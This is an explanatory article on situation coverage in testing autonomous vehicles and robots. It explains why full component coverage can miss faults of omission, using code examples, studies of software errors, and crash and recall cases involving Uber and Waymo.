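# Why component coverage can miss situations an autonomous system was never designed for, and how situation coverage tries to find them

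## Components, situations and test coverage

Situation coverage is the share of a listed range of outside circumstances in which engineers have tested an autonomous system, meaning a robot, vehicle or drone that acts with little or no human supervision. Older measures of software testing mostly count the parts of the program that the tests have run, such as lines of code. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed the newer measure in a University of York report, *Situation coverage*, because a machine can get into circumstances for which its designers wrote nothing.

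### The car and the road

For most of the field's history, engineers built a self-driving car as a chain of separate components. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors collect raw data. A perception module uses the data to identify objects, such as vans and pedestrians, and the drivable road. A prediction module forecasts where moving objects will go over the next several seconds. A planning module works out a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

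For a tester, a component can be one of these modules or something much smaller inside it, such as a function, a branch (one of the ways a program can go at a decision point) or a path (a whole route through the code from entry to exit).

Suppose an autonomous car is on a two-lane country road behind a lorry carrying half a prefabricated house, which sticks out over the centre line. Cars are coming the other way, the road is wet, and the lorry driver might pull into the next lay-by. An engineer can list the car's components, such as the object detector and the planner, by reading its design. The lorry, the rain and the oncoming traffic are part of the car's surroundings, and they are there whether or not anyone wrote code to handle wide loads. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) uses the same case of overtaking an over-wide vehicle.

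The neat chain is now a simplification. Nebot and Berrio Perez date a decisive shift to 2024 and 2025, when end-to-end systems began to outperform modular ones. In an end-to-end system, engineers train a neural network to turn raw sensor input directly into steering and acceleration. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes other end-to-end designs that keep much internal structure, which engineers train around the final driving behaviour.

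This matters for testing because it is less obvious which components to list when most of the old branches are gone. A list of things that can happen on a country road does not depend on how engineers built the car.

### What a coverage figure measures

Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so testers need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for deciding when a set of tests is good enough. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a criterion C in two ways, using a program p, its specification s (the written statement of what it should do) and a set of tests t. As a stopping rule, C(p, s, t) is either true or false, and testing can stop when it is true. As a measurement, C(p, s, t) is a number from 0 to 1, and a higher number means more adequate testing. Testers can turn the measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold,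 say 0.9, and stopping when the number reaches it.

Coverage is a measurement of this kind, and a very simple one:

coverage = items the tests have exercised ÷ items on the list

If a program has 2,000 statements and the tests run 1,700 of them, statement coverage is 85%. Branch coverage counts branches instead of statements and is harder to satisfy. If a program's only instruction is "if there is an obstacle ahead, brake", one test with an obstacle runs every statement. Full branch coverage also requires a test with a clear road, to check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) accordingly ranks statement coverage as a relatively weak criterion and branch coverage as a stronger one.

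The denominator of a coverage score deserves as much attention as the numerator. Someone has to list what should be tested, and anything they leave out cannot lower the score.

Software can still be faulty after its tests reach 100% coverage, which means only that the tests reached everything on the list. In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for criteria that would guarantee that software which passed an adequate set of tests contained no errors. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets the conditions for such a guarantee, and they settled for workable approximations. When Zhu and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear how a given criterion relates to the reliability of software that passes it.

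Engineers use coverage to judge existing tests and to guide the creation of new ones. They can check what a finished set of tests missed, even if experts wrote the tests by hand without thinking about coverage. If a branch has never run, a tester or a test-generating program can build a case that reaches it. According to the textbook chapter *Structural Testing*, testers in practice are less interested in whether they have finished than in using the gaps to decide what to try next. Alexander and colleagues are wary of letting a computer generate tests from the coverage criterion alone, and suspect that situation coverage will be most valuable as a check on tests from other sources.

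### The specification and the world

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether that specification is right for the world the system will work in.

A car can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the specification includes the rule "when overtaking, move fully into the opposite lane", and the people who wrote it assumed that the vehicle in front would fit inside its own lane. Engineers test the rule behind vans, buses and tractors, and the car complies every time, so it passes verification. Then the car comes up behind half a house being transported by road, part of which extends into the opposite lane. It waits for a gap in the traffic, moves fully into that lane as the rule requires, and hits the house. The fault was in the specification, so further tests of whether the car obeys it would not have revealed the fault.

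A specification doesn't have to cover the whole world, because makers can state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend the system to operate. The usual definition comes from the engineering society SAE, and the British standards body BSI reprints it in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The definition allows for restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and for traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a maker might limit a car to two-lane rural roads, in daylight, at up to 80 kilometres an hour. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard for specifying ODDs, gives a "level 5" vehicle an unlimited ODD because it can operate everywhere.

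Regulators have taken up the idea. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, published by the law firm Sidley in March 2026, describes a draft UN regulation that would require manufacturers to specify their automated driving system's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules that June.

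An ODD defines the conditions in which the car has to behave well, but it does not list everything the car could meet there. An ODD of "two-lane rural roads, in daylight, at up to 80 kilometres an hour" does not exclude a lorry carrying half a house, but nothing in that description would remind a tester to try one.

### Why much of the testing happens in simulation

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) describes trying such cases on real roads as "quite risky and costly". It is also slow, because the cases testers most want to see are often rare. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Its engineers simulate situations that a test fleet could not count on finding, including tornadoes, snow in a tropical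 city and an encounter with an elephant.

Simulation also makes coverage easier to measure, because a simulator holds the exact position of every object and a program can check which circumstances a test actually contained. Testers can also repeat a run. In Hawkins and Alexander's simulator, one number fixes the starting map and another fixes the random choices made during the run, so anyone with both numbers can reproduce a failure exactly.

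Simulated tests are only as good as the simulator. Some newer simulators generate their traffic scenes with AI and do not always produce the scene the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, for example, may produce a daytime scene with only cars. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 360 requests to one such simulator and counted 304 of the resulting runs as fully realised and 56 as only partially realised. Counting requests alone would therefore have overstated the coverage. Under new UN rules, manufacturers must use track tests and real-world trials as well as simulation, and their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

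### Four kinds of coverage

Testers of autonomous systems can fill in the bottom of the coverage fraction with at least four different lists. Here is what each would mean for the car behind the wide lorry:

- Component coverage is the share of the system's components that the tests have exercised, so it can reach 100% once every listed part of the car's software has run, with or without a wide lorry on the road. (The York papers call this system coverage.)
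- Requirements coverage is the share of the written requirements that the tests have checked, so the lorry comes into it only if somebody wrote a requirement that concerns wide vehicles.
- Scenario coverage is the share of a set of scripted event sequences that the tests have played through, for instance one in which the lorry holds a steady speed, an oncoming car passes at the tenth second and the road then stays clear.
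- Situation coverage is the share of a listed range of situations that the tests have reached, and one of these might be "wide lorry ahead, oncoming traffic, wet road", with everything after the first moment left open.

A scenario is a fixed sequence of events, while a situation is a starting state plus rules that allow it to develop in several ways. In the scenario, the oncoming car passes at the tenth second whatever the self-driving car does. In the situation, if the self-driving car edges out early, the oncoming driver may brake and the lorry driver may move over, so the planner has to handle road conditions that the scenario did not include. Alexander and colleagues stress this difference because they think much of the behaviour worth testing appears only after a robot has left the expected course of events and has to respond to trouble.

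Not all writers use the words this way. In their intersection study, Tahir and Alexander use "situation" only for the initial configuration, before the simulation starts. Cui and colleagues extend "scenario" to mean a whole family of possible runs that depend on how the car under test behaves, which is nearly what the York group means by "situation". But *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) still separates scenario, situation and requirements coverage.

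To count situations, testers divide them by features such as lighting or junction shape and treat each combination as one item. The York researchers took this approach from software testing, which had long used coverage measures. They argued that anyone who declares an autonomous robot adequately tested is already claiming that it has been through an adequate range of situations, and that it is better to support that claim with a list of situations and the number tested.

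The idea spread slowly at first. In *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) reviewed the literature up to August 2019 and found 26 relevant publications. Of these, 12 used requirements coverage, 8 scenario coverage and 6 situation coverage. These counts depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, because 12 of the 26 papers did not name a coverage criterion and the reviewers had to infer one.

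Alexander and colleagues meant situation coverage to be used alongside the other measures, and they call it unwise to rely on any single one. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) follow that advice in *SCALOFT*, a later York study that tests a simulated drone in a mine. They assume that engineers have already achieved sufficient coverage of the drone's components, and then vary the light, the obstacles and the people around it.

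## Why full component coverage can leave a missing behaviour undetected

Component coverage takes its list of things to test from the system itself. If the designers never built a behaviour, the list has no entry for it, and coverage can reach 100% without any test of the situation that required it. Alexander and colleagues make this the central argument of their 2015 York report and introduce it with a story about a delivery robot.

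### The courier robot and the snow

Suppose a courier robot is driving along a fast city road in cold weather, scanning for ice. A driver ahead crashes into another car and a pile-up begins. The robot calculates that it can leave the road and skid to a halt on the grass before it reaches a crowd of children. As its wheels touch the verge, it adjusts its driving for grass. But snow covers the verge, none of the robot's software can deal with snow, and the robot keeps sliding towards the children even with its brakes locked.

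Nothing in the robot had broken. The ice detection checked for ice, the planner found an escape route, and the driving settings changed when they should have. Engineers could have tested all of these beforehand and reported full component coverage.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Component coverage counts only components that exist.
2. A robot can meet a circumstance for which nobody built a component.
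3. A test in that circumstance may run only components that ordinary tests also run.
4. So a set of tests can run every component and never include that circumstance.

Robots meet circumstances nobody designed them for. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the modest example of a robot that parks cars for their owners. They ask whether it will notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked car, and what it will do if someone runs after it, yelling. They expect the next generation of autonomous systems to work in conditions that nobody can predict during development, partly because new kinds of objects and events keep appearing, and partly because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

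The same reasoning applies to the over-wide vehicle that Hawkins and Alexander describe, if a car's motion control has no logic for overtaking one. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) describes a courier robot in a hallway with two people carrying a large sheet of glass. The robot detects both people correctly, treats the space between them as empty, and drives into the glass.

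Testers might try to avoid this problem by listing circumstances to test instead of code. According to Alexander and colleagues, a 2008 article by M. Thompson on unmanned systems leads to the rule that testers should try every circumstance the software treats differently. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, they test in all three. This rule is better than running every line, but the circumstances still come from the software, so testers who follow it may never find out that the robot has no behaviour for snow.

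### A program with three branches

A small program shows why a test in snow can leave the coverage score unchanged. A classifier assigns one of three labels to a camera image of the ground, and the planner then decides how much room to leave for braking. The distances are approximate, for a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

```
surface = classify(image)     # "dry", "wet" or "icy"

if surface == "dry":  braking_room = 15 metres
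if surface == "wet":  braking_room = 25 metres
if surface == "icy":  braking_room = 100 metres
```

The engineers run three tests, on a dry road, a wet road and an icy road. Each test runs a different branch, so branch coverage is 3/3.

In a fourth test, the robot drives on snow, where it needs about 50 metres to stop. The classifier has no label for snow and returns "dry", so the planner runs the "dry" branch and leaves only 15 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle ahead. The test has exposed a serious fault, but coverage is still 3/3 because the earlier test on a dry road had already run that branch.

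The snow test adds no coverage, and engineers sometimes trim large sets of tests by removing the ones that add none. Marick (1997), in *Classic Testing Mistakes*, calls this dangerous because most bugs depend on how a line of code runs, not just on whether it runs. A team that trimmed its tests this way would delete the snow test, the only one that had found the fault.

Suppose the team keeps the test and fixes the program by giving the classifier a fourth label, "snow", and the planner a fourth branch that leaves 50 metres. If the engineers then run only the original three tests, coverage drops from 100% to 75%, even though the robot is safer. Component coverage shows the gap in the tests only after somebody has noticed snow and written code for it.

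A programmer could have avoided some of this with an "else" branch, which runs when none of the listed cases applies. If the planner slowed to walking pace on any surface that isn't dry, wet or icy, the program would have a fourth branch, and the three tests would cover only three of the four. To cover the last one, a tester would have to look for a surface that reaches the "else", such as snow.

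But the "else" has to be reachable. The classifier above can return only three labels, so no image would lead to a fourth branch. A tester who investigated the uncovered branch would conclude that it was dead code and take it off the list. To make it reachable, the programmer must let the classifier return "unknown" as well. Even then, a patch of mud might produce "unknown" and bring the score to 4/4 while the classifier still labelled snow as "dry".

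The "else" also has to be separate from the normal case. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code checks for the fatal error, and its "else" assumes success. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, give 100% coverage. A recoverable error would also go to the "else", and the program would continue as though the function had succeeded.

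### What the argument does and does not prove

Alexander and colleagues claim only that component coverage "would not necessarily" have identified the courier's problem. For the small program, at least one set of tests runs every branch without including snow, but other sets do include it. A tester could have used snow, wet road and ice as the three tests. The snow test would have run the "dry" branch, coverage would have been 3/3, and the engineers would have seen the robot crash.

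So a set of tests can achieve full component coverage and still either find the fault or miss it. The chance that the tests include snow depends on how the testers choose them. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the surfaces the classifier labels "dry" is really snow, and that testers pick from those surfaces at random. Each test of the "dry" branch then has a 2% chance of landing on snow, and the testers would need 35 tests for a better than even chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). The first test is enough to cover the branch, so the other 34 would not increase branch coverage.

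A good tester can still do well with component coverage, and many do. Marick advises looking at code the tests have not run, stepping back, and asking what kind of test is missing. For example, if the tests never reached some of the error handling in a dialog box, the tester should think about all the mistakes a user could make there, and may then discover that several error checks don't exist. The tester finds these missing checks by thinking about users, because the coverage tool has no record of them.

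### Unsensed, misread or badly combined

A missing behaviour can come about in different ways, and they are not equally hard for component coverage.

Sometimes no component senses the circumstance. If the robot relies on a camera that cannot detect the sheet of glass, the object detector correctly finds two people, and the planner steers between them, which would be right if the space were empty. Every value in the program is the same whether or not the people are carrying glass, so a tester could run every branch, and every path through the branches, with ordinary pedestrians.

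In other cases a component responds to the circumstance but misreads it, as when it labels snow "dry". Alexander and colleagues give another example, in which a courier robot meets an ice-cream van with an object on its roof that looks roughly like a missile or a tank gun. The robot goes into "panic evasive mode", crosses the opposing lane and drives through a garden fence. The evasive manoeuvre may have passed all its tests even though nobody had tested it as a response to an ice-cream van.

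The remaining possibility is that every component works by itself and the combination fails. Imagine a robot whose camera module has a day mode and a night mode, and whose braking module has a dry setting and a wet setting. In night mode the camera can overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to 5 metres, which its designers consider acceptable. The dry setting leaves 10 metres to spare and the wet setting leaves 3, which the braking designers consider acceptable too. The engineers run two tests:

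- On a wet road by day, the distance is accurate and the robot stops with 3 metres to spare.
- On a dry road at night, the distance is 5 metres out and the robot still stops with 5 metres to spare.

Together, these two tests run both modes and both settings, so coverage is 4/4. On a wet road at night, the robot can misjudge the distance by 5 metres when it has only 3 metres to spare, and hit the obstacle.

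The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker dealt with this problem in the 1980s, when she proposed a set of properties that any good rule for judging tests should have. One of them is anticomposition. Take two programs, P and Q, where P passes its results to Q. Write C(P, T) for the statement that the set of tests T is adequate for P, and P(T) for the values that P passes on when testers run T. Anticomposition requires that for some P, Q and T:

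C(P, T) is true, C(Q, P(T)) is true, and C(P followed by Q, T) is false.

In words, tests that are good enough for each part must sometimes fall short for the whole.

In branch coverage, the branches of "P followed by Q" are the branches of P plus the branches of Q. If the tests have run every branch of P and every branch of Q, the combined score is automatically 100%. Branch coverage therefore can't reveal that no test has combined the night mode with the wet setting.

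Path coverage can reveal the untested combination, because it counts whole routes through the program. The robot has 2 × 2 = 4 routes and the engineers have tried two of them, so they would see 2/4 and know to test a wet road at night. However, the number of routes grows quickly, and ten two-way decisions in a row already give 1,024. A stricter form of component coverage would help here in principle, but it would not help with the glass or the snow. The three-branch program, for example, has exactly three routes, and none of them is for snow.

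### How many faults are faults of omission

Software testers knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to robots. They call a missing behaviour a fault of omission, and existing code that does the wrong thing a fault of commission. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) used an example to explain why tests can be unreliable even when they exercise all of a program's statements, decision conditions or paths. Marick pointed out in 1997 that coverage can't measure how well you would have tested "needed code that was left out of the program".

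The most useful count of how often this happens comes from Glass (1981), *Persistent Software Errors*, which studied errors that had survived until the software was in use. Glass took two software systems for military aircraft, one with about half a million instructions and up to 150 programmers, the other with about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. He read the 100 most recent error reports from each, handwritten by the programmers, and sorted them into categories he made up as he went along.

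The largest category was "omitted logic", meaning that necessary code was missing. It accounted for 60 of the 200 errors (30%), with 36 on the larger project and 24 on the smaller. The next largest category, failure to reset data, accounted for 23.

The 30% needs careful interpretation because one person did all the sorting and Glass let an error count in more than one category. He also says that failure to reset data is almost always a kind of omitted logic, so the two figures can't simply be added together. Most importantly, earlier checks had failed to catch these errors. If omissions are harder to catch than other errors, they will make up a larger share of these errors than of all the errors programmers make.

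*Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering* (Glass, 2001) gives a higher figure, attributing roughly 35% of defects to missing logic paths and another 40% to unusual combinations of paths. On those numbers, full coverage could detect only about 25% of defects. The column is an opinion piece by someone who knew the field well, but it cites no study or method for the numbers, so the 1981 count is better evidence.

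Neither figure shows whether testers had already run the code around the omission. Cline and Werner (1994) studied this question in *An Empirical Study of the Branch Coverage of Different Fault Classes*, using 98 faults found in the field in a transaction-processing product of more than five million lines. For each fault, they identified the branches that programmers had to change to fix it and checked whether the pre-release tests had exercised those branches.

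One of their fault classes, "undefined state", is very close to the courier's problem. It means that the system got into a state its designers had not anticipated. For example, a message to end a session arrives before the session has finished starting, and the program has no code for that. Fixing the 17 faults in this class meant changing 35 branches, and the tests had already run 23 of them (65.7%). For 11 of the 17 faults, the tests had run every branch that later needed changing.

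All 17 faults came from an older group of modules in which the tests had run 57.3% of branches overall. The branches that needed fixing were therefore tested no less than the rest, and perhaps slightly more, though the numbers are small. Cline and Werner explain that the usual fix was to add branches for a special case. The tests had run the average case through the same code but never the special one.

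By contrast, the tests in the same study had run only 30.4% of the branches affected by data faults, such as miscalculations. The researchers think more coverage would probably have found more of these faults, but for overall fault detection they recommend testing the covered code in more varied ways and adding more special cases, even if the coverage figure hardly rises.

The evidence is decades old and comes from aircraft and business software, not robots, but it gives good reason to take faults of omission seriously. In Glass's sample, they were the most common kind of error to remain once software was in use. In Cline and Werner's sample, most of the code around them had already passed its tests.

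### When the component is a neural network

A programmer wrote the "icy" branch for ice, and anyone who reads the code can see that there is no branch for snow. A neural network has no such branches. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and passes on a number. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons.

Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for finding behaviour missing from a neural network. A typical network processes every image with the same multiplication and addition instructions, so testing it with a single photograph of a dry road can execute nearly all the code.

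Researchers proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement. A neuron counts as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test, and the score is the number of covered neurons divided by the total. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and tests using only photographs of dry, wet and icy roads have activated all of them, giving 100% coverage. A photograph of snow then activates 300 neurons. Because earlier tests had already activated those neurons, coverage stays at 100% whether the network recognises the snow or mistakes it for dry road.

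The list still comes from the system, so the 2015 argument carries over, but with two differences.

A neural network always produces some answer, and the answer may be right. A hand-written planner with no code for snow can handle it properly only by luck, but a network trained without examples of snow may still treat it as slippery, because snow shares some features with ice. The only way to find out whether the behaviour is missing is to test the network in snow.

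The other is that an engineer can't find the missing circumstance by reading the list of neurons. Someone who reads "dry, wet, icy" may well think of snow, but reading "neurons 1 to 1,000" won't help, since in general no single neuron stands for a particular circumstance. Stricter versions of neuron coverage also count outputs outside the range seen in training, which is a little like having a reachable "else", so a strange image may score as something new. But many harmless images can also score as new, and the engineer can't tell from the score which circumstance is missing.

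Neuron coverage has also worked badly as a guide to generating tests. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues altered images to raise neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used less natural images, and produced predictions more skewed towards particular classes. This is evidence against trying to maximise neuron coverage, but it doesn't show that low coverage is harmless, and the study covered image classifiers, not whole vehicles.

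Harel and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in the accuracy and explainability of learned components, because someone would still have to decide what the robot should do in conditions that nobody has described.

### Requirements and scenarios

Alexander and colleagues apply the same reasoning to requirements coverage and scenario coverage. If the courier's requirements mention only dry, wet and icy roads, testers can check every requirement and never think of snow.

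Even thorough requirements writers can miss a behaviour the system needs, because they usually know what harm to prevent but not all the ways it can happen. They know that a robot car must not run over a pedestrian, for example, but few people would foresee that a car unable to tell people from lifelike statues might skid and hit one pedestrian to avoid three mannequins.

Having separate testers helps less than one would hope. Alexander and colleagues point out that testers may make the same wrong assumptions as the programmers, and so miss the faults those assumptions cause. Glass's 2001 column lists "omitting deep design details" among the errors that most programmers make, and gives such shared errors as one reason why having several programmers write the same software independently never works as well as promised.

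Scenario coverage has a different weakness. A team can write a scenario with snow in it, but Alexander and colleagues expect a team to write fairly few scenarios and explore each one narrowly. A script for the courier might end when the robot avoids the pile-up, before it reaches the snow.

### The objection from aviation

Engineers who build aircraft software could fairly object that they don't use coverage this way. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they derive their tests from the requirements rather than from a list of branches, run them, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests reached. They use coverage to check the tests, not to prove that the requirements are complete.

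For the most critical software the check is a demanding one called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead and the gap is closing, brake hard". Three tests are enough:

- With an obstacle and a closing gap, the robot brakes.
- With no obstacle, everything else being equal, it doesn't.
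- With an obstacle but no closing gap, it doesn't.

Now suppose that the rule should have had a third condition, "and the surface has enough grip", because hard braking on snow locks the wheels. MC/DC would require a fourth test, with an obstacle, a closing gap and a slippery surface, but only once a programmer had written the third condition. Glass also had a category for this in 1981, "IF statement too simple", and found 11 cases among his 200.

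MC/DC by itself therefore has the same limit as branch coverage. The aviation engineer's point is that it isn't used by itself, and the combination with requirements is indeed much stronger. For snow there are four possibilities:

| Is there a requirement for snow? | Is there code for snow? | What the combined method does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A test based on the requirement runs the code |
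| Yes | No | The test fails and exposes the missing code |
| No | Yes | The coverage check shows code that no test has run, unless another test happened to run it |
| No | No | No test fails and no code is left over |

So the method catches a behaviour that is missing from the code or the requirements, but not both. The courier robot is in the last row.

Whether a test based on the requirements can find an omission depends on where the omission was made. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes coding, design and requirements omissions. If the requirements include snow handling and the designer or programmer forgets it, such a test can find the fault, but if nobody asked for snow handling, there is no requirement to base a test on.

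The 1981 figures support the aviation engineer here. Glass counted 60 cases of omitted logic and only 11 of inadequate requirements. The categories overlap, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that most of the omissions arose later, in detailed design and code. Glass thought that rigorous tests based on comprehensive specifications could catch most persistent errors early.

Alexander and colleagues think DO-178C is justified in requiring MC/DC, because MC/DC is one part of a broader safety effort. But they call the explicit rationale for trusting it in safety-critical work "extremely flimsy", and cite research that found weaknesses in test sets that complied with the previous version of the standard.

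That effort includes safety analysis, in which engineers work through what could go wrong and may realise they have missed a requirement. Alexander and colleagues call tests based on such analysis "a strong rival" to their own method, but they caution that people mostly do the analysis by hand and on paper, which becomes difficult when events and circumstances combine in complicated ways.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how complete a set of requirements can be. For software with a well-understood job, careful engineers may get close, so few faults will fall in the last row of the table. A courier robot on public streets has to cope with weather, road works, children and ice-cream vans, most of which have nothing to do with delivering parcels. Its designers are much more likely to leave something out of both the requirements and the code, and they can't find out what it was from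 either.

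## Crashes and recalls involving circumstances the design had left out

It is easy to invent a robot, like the courier, that lacks the behaviour it needs, so accident reports and recall filings are a better test of the argument. The argument explains a failure only if the design lacked a suitable response to the circumstance and the existing parts worked more or less as their makers intended. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Waymo's trouble during a 2025 power cut come close to meeting both conditions. Waymo's incidents in closed freeway lanes meet them only in part, and a fault that sent its cars past stopped school buses meets neither.

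### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

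The conditions that evening were within the limits Uber had set for its tests. In Tempe, the company allowed testing by day or night at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) on urban and rural roads other than highways. The car was traveling at about 44 mph on a dry street with working street lights.

Its software predicted where an object would go from the object's class and its past positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the "goal" of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software threw away its past positions and started again. Herzberg's class changed many times:

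| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
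| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 50 metres away from her and needed about 42 metres to stop at the hardest braking its designers allowed. But the software had no record of her walking steadily across the road, so it didn't predict that she would keep walking.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the pause, the design allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an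 alert and began to slow down gently. It was still going 39 mph just before it hit her.

The design had no way to predict the path of somebody whose class kept changing as they crossed, as Herzberg's did. According to the NTSB's final report, the software gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classing them as pedestrians. It never classed Herzberg as one. An NTSB document published shortly before the final report, quoted in Fortune (2019), is therefore slightly too strong in stating that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

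Most of the parts worked as Uber intended. The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the rule about past positions, the one-second pause and the limit on braking were all deliberate. The classifier did make mistakes, but Uber expected some from a system still under development. A team could have tested every one of these rules with parked cars, cyclists keeping to their lane, unidentified objects and pedestrians on crosswalks.

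The missing behaviour only partly explains the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber chose both this and the limit on braking, so neither was an unforeseen circumstance.

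Afterwards Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the software reclassifies it, and to brake as hard as allowed even when that can only make a collision less severe. It also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while the car drove itself.

Testers who list situations call each feature that varies between them an axis. Two axes would have led testers to this test: where a pedestrian crosses, and what the pedestrian is pushing or carrying. Varying only the first might not have been enough, because the software might have kept classifying an ordinary pedestrian between junctions correctly, predicted the crossing and passed.

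### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and the cars occasionally ask for confirmation before going ahead.

That Saturday the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

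According to Waymo, the parts worked as designed. The cars recognised the dark traffic lights and applied the rule. The confirmation requests, a precaution from the early days of the service, had worked in smaller outages. The design had no good way to handle a large fleet requesting help at once. Waymo has an interest in how the day is seen, though it admits that its cars contributed to the jams.

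Testing one car would not reveal the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars normally send 20. A car at a dark junction gets a quick answer and passes its test, however often engineers repeat it. Now suppose an outage raises the rate to 150 a minute. The queue grows by 50 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 500 are waiting, and the next car to send a request waits five minutes at its junction.

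A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That may be difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

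The missing axis here is the number of traffic signals that fail together, with values such as one junction, one street and a third of the city. A tester could easily overlook it, because a junction with failed signals looks much the same from inside the car whether or not the next junction's signals are working.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is harder to classify. The company reported it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). According to the report, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on six occasions in April 2026 and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

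Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. This looks mostly like a failure of existing behaviour. The remedy "improved" the recognition of construction zones and changed their priority, which suggests that the software could already recognise them to some extent and gave them some priority.

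But the remedy also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a construction zone. If that behaviour was new, the original design had covered how to avoid construction zones but not what to do inside one. The recall therefore probably involved both an omission in the design and faults in existing components.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped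 using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

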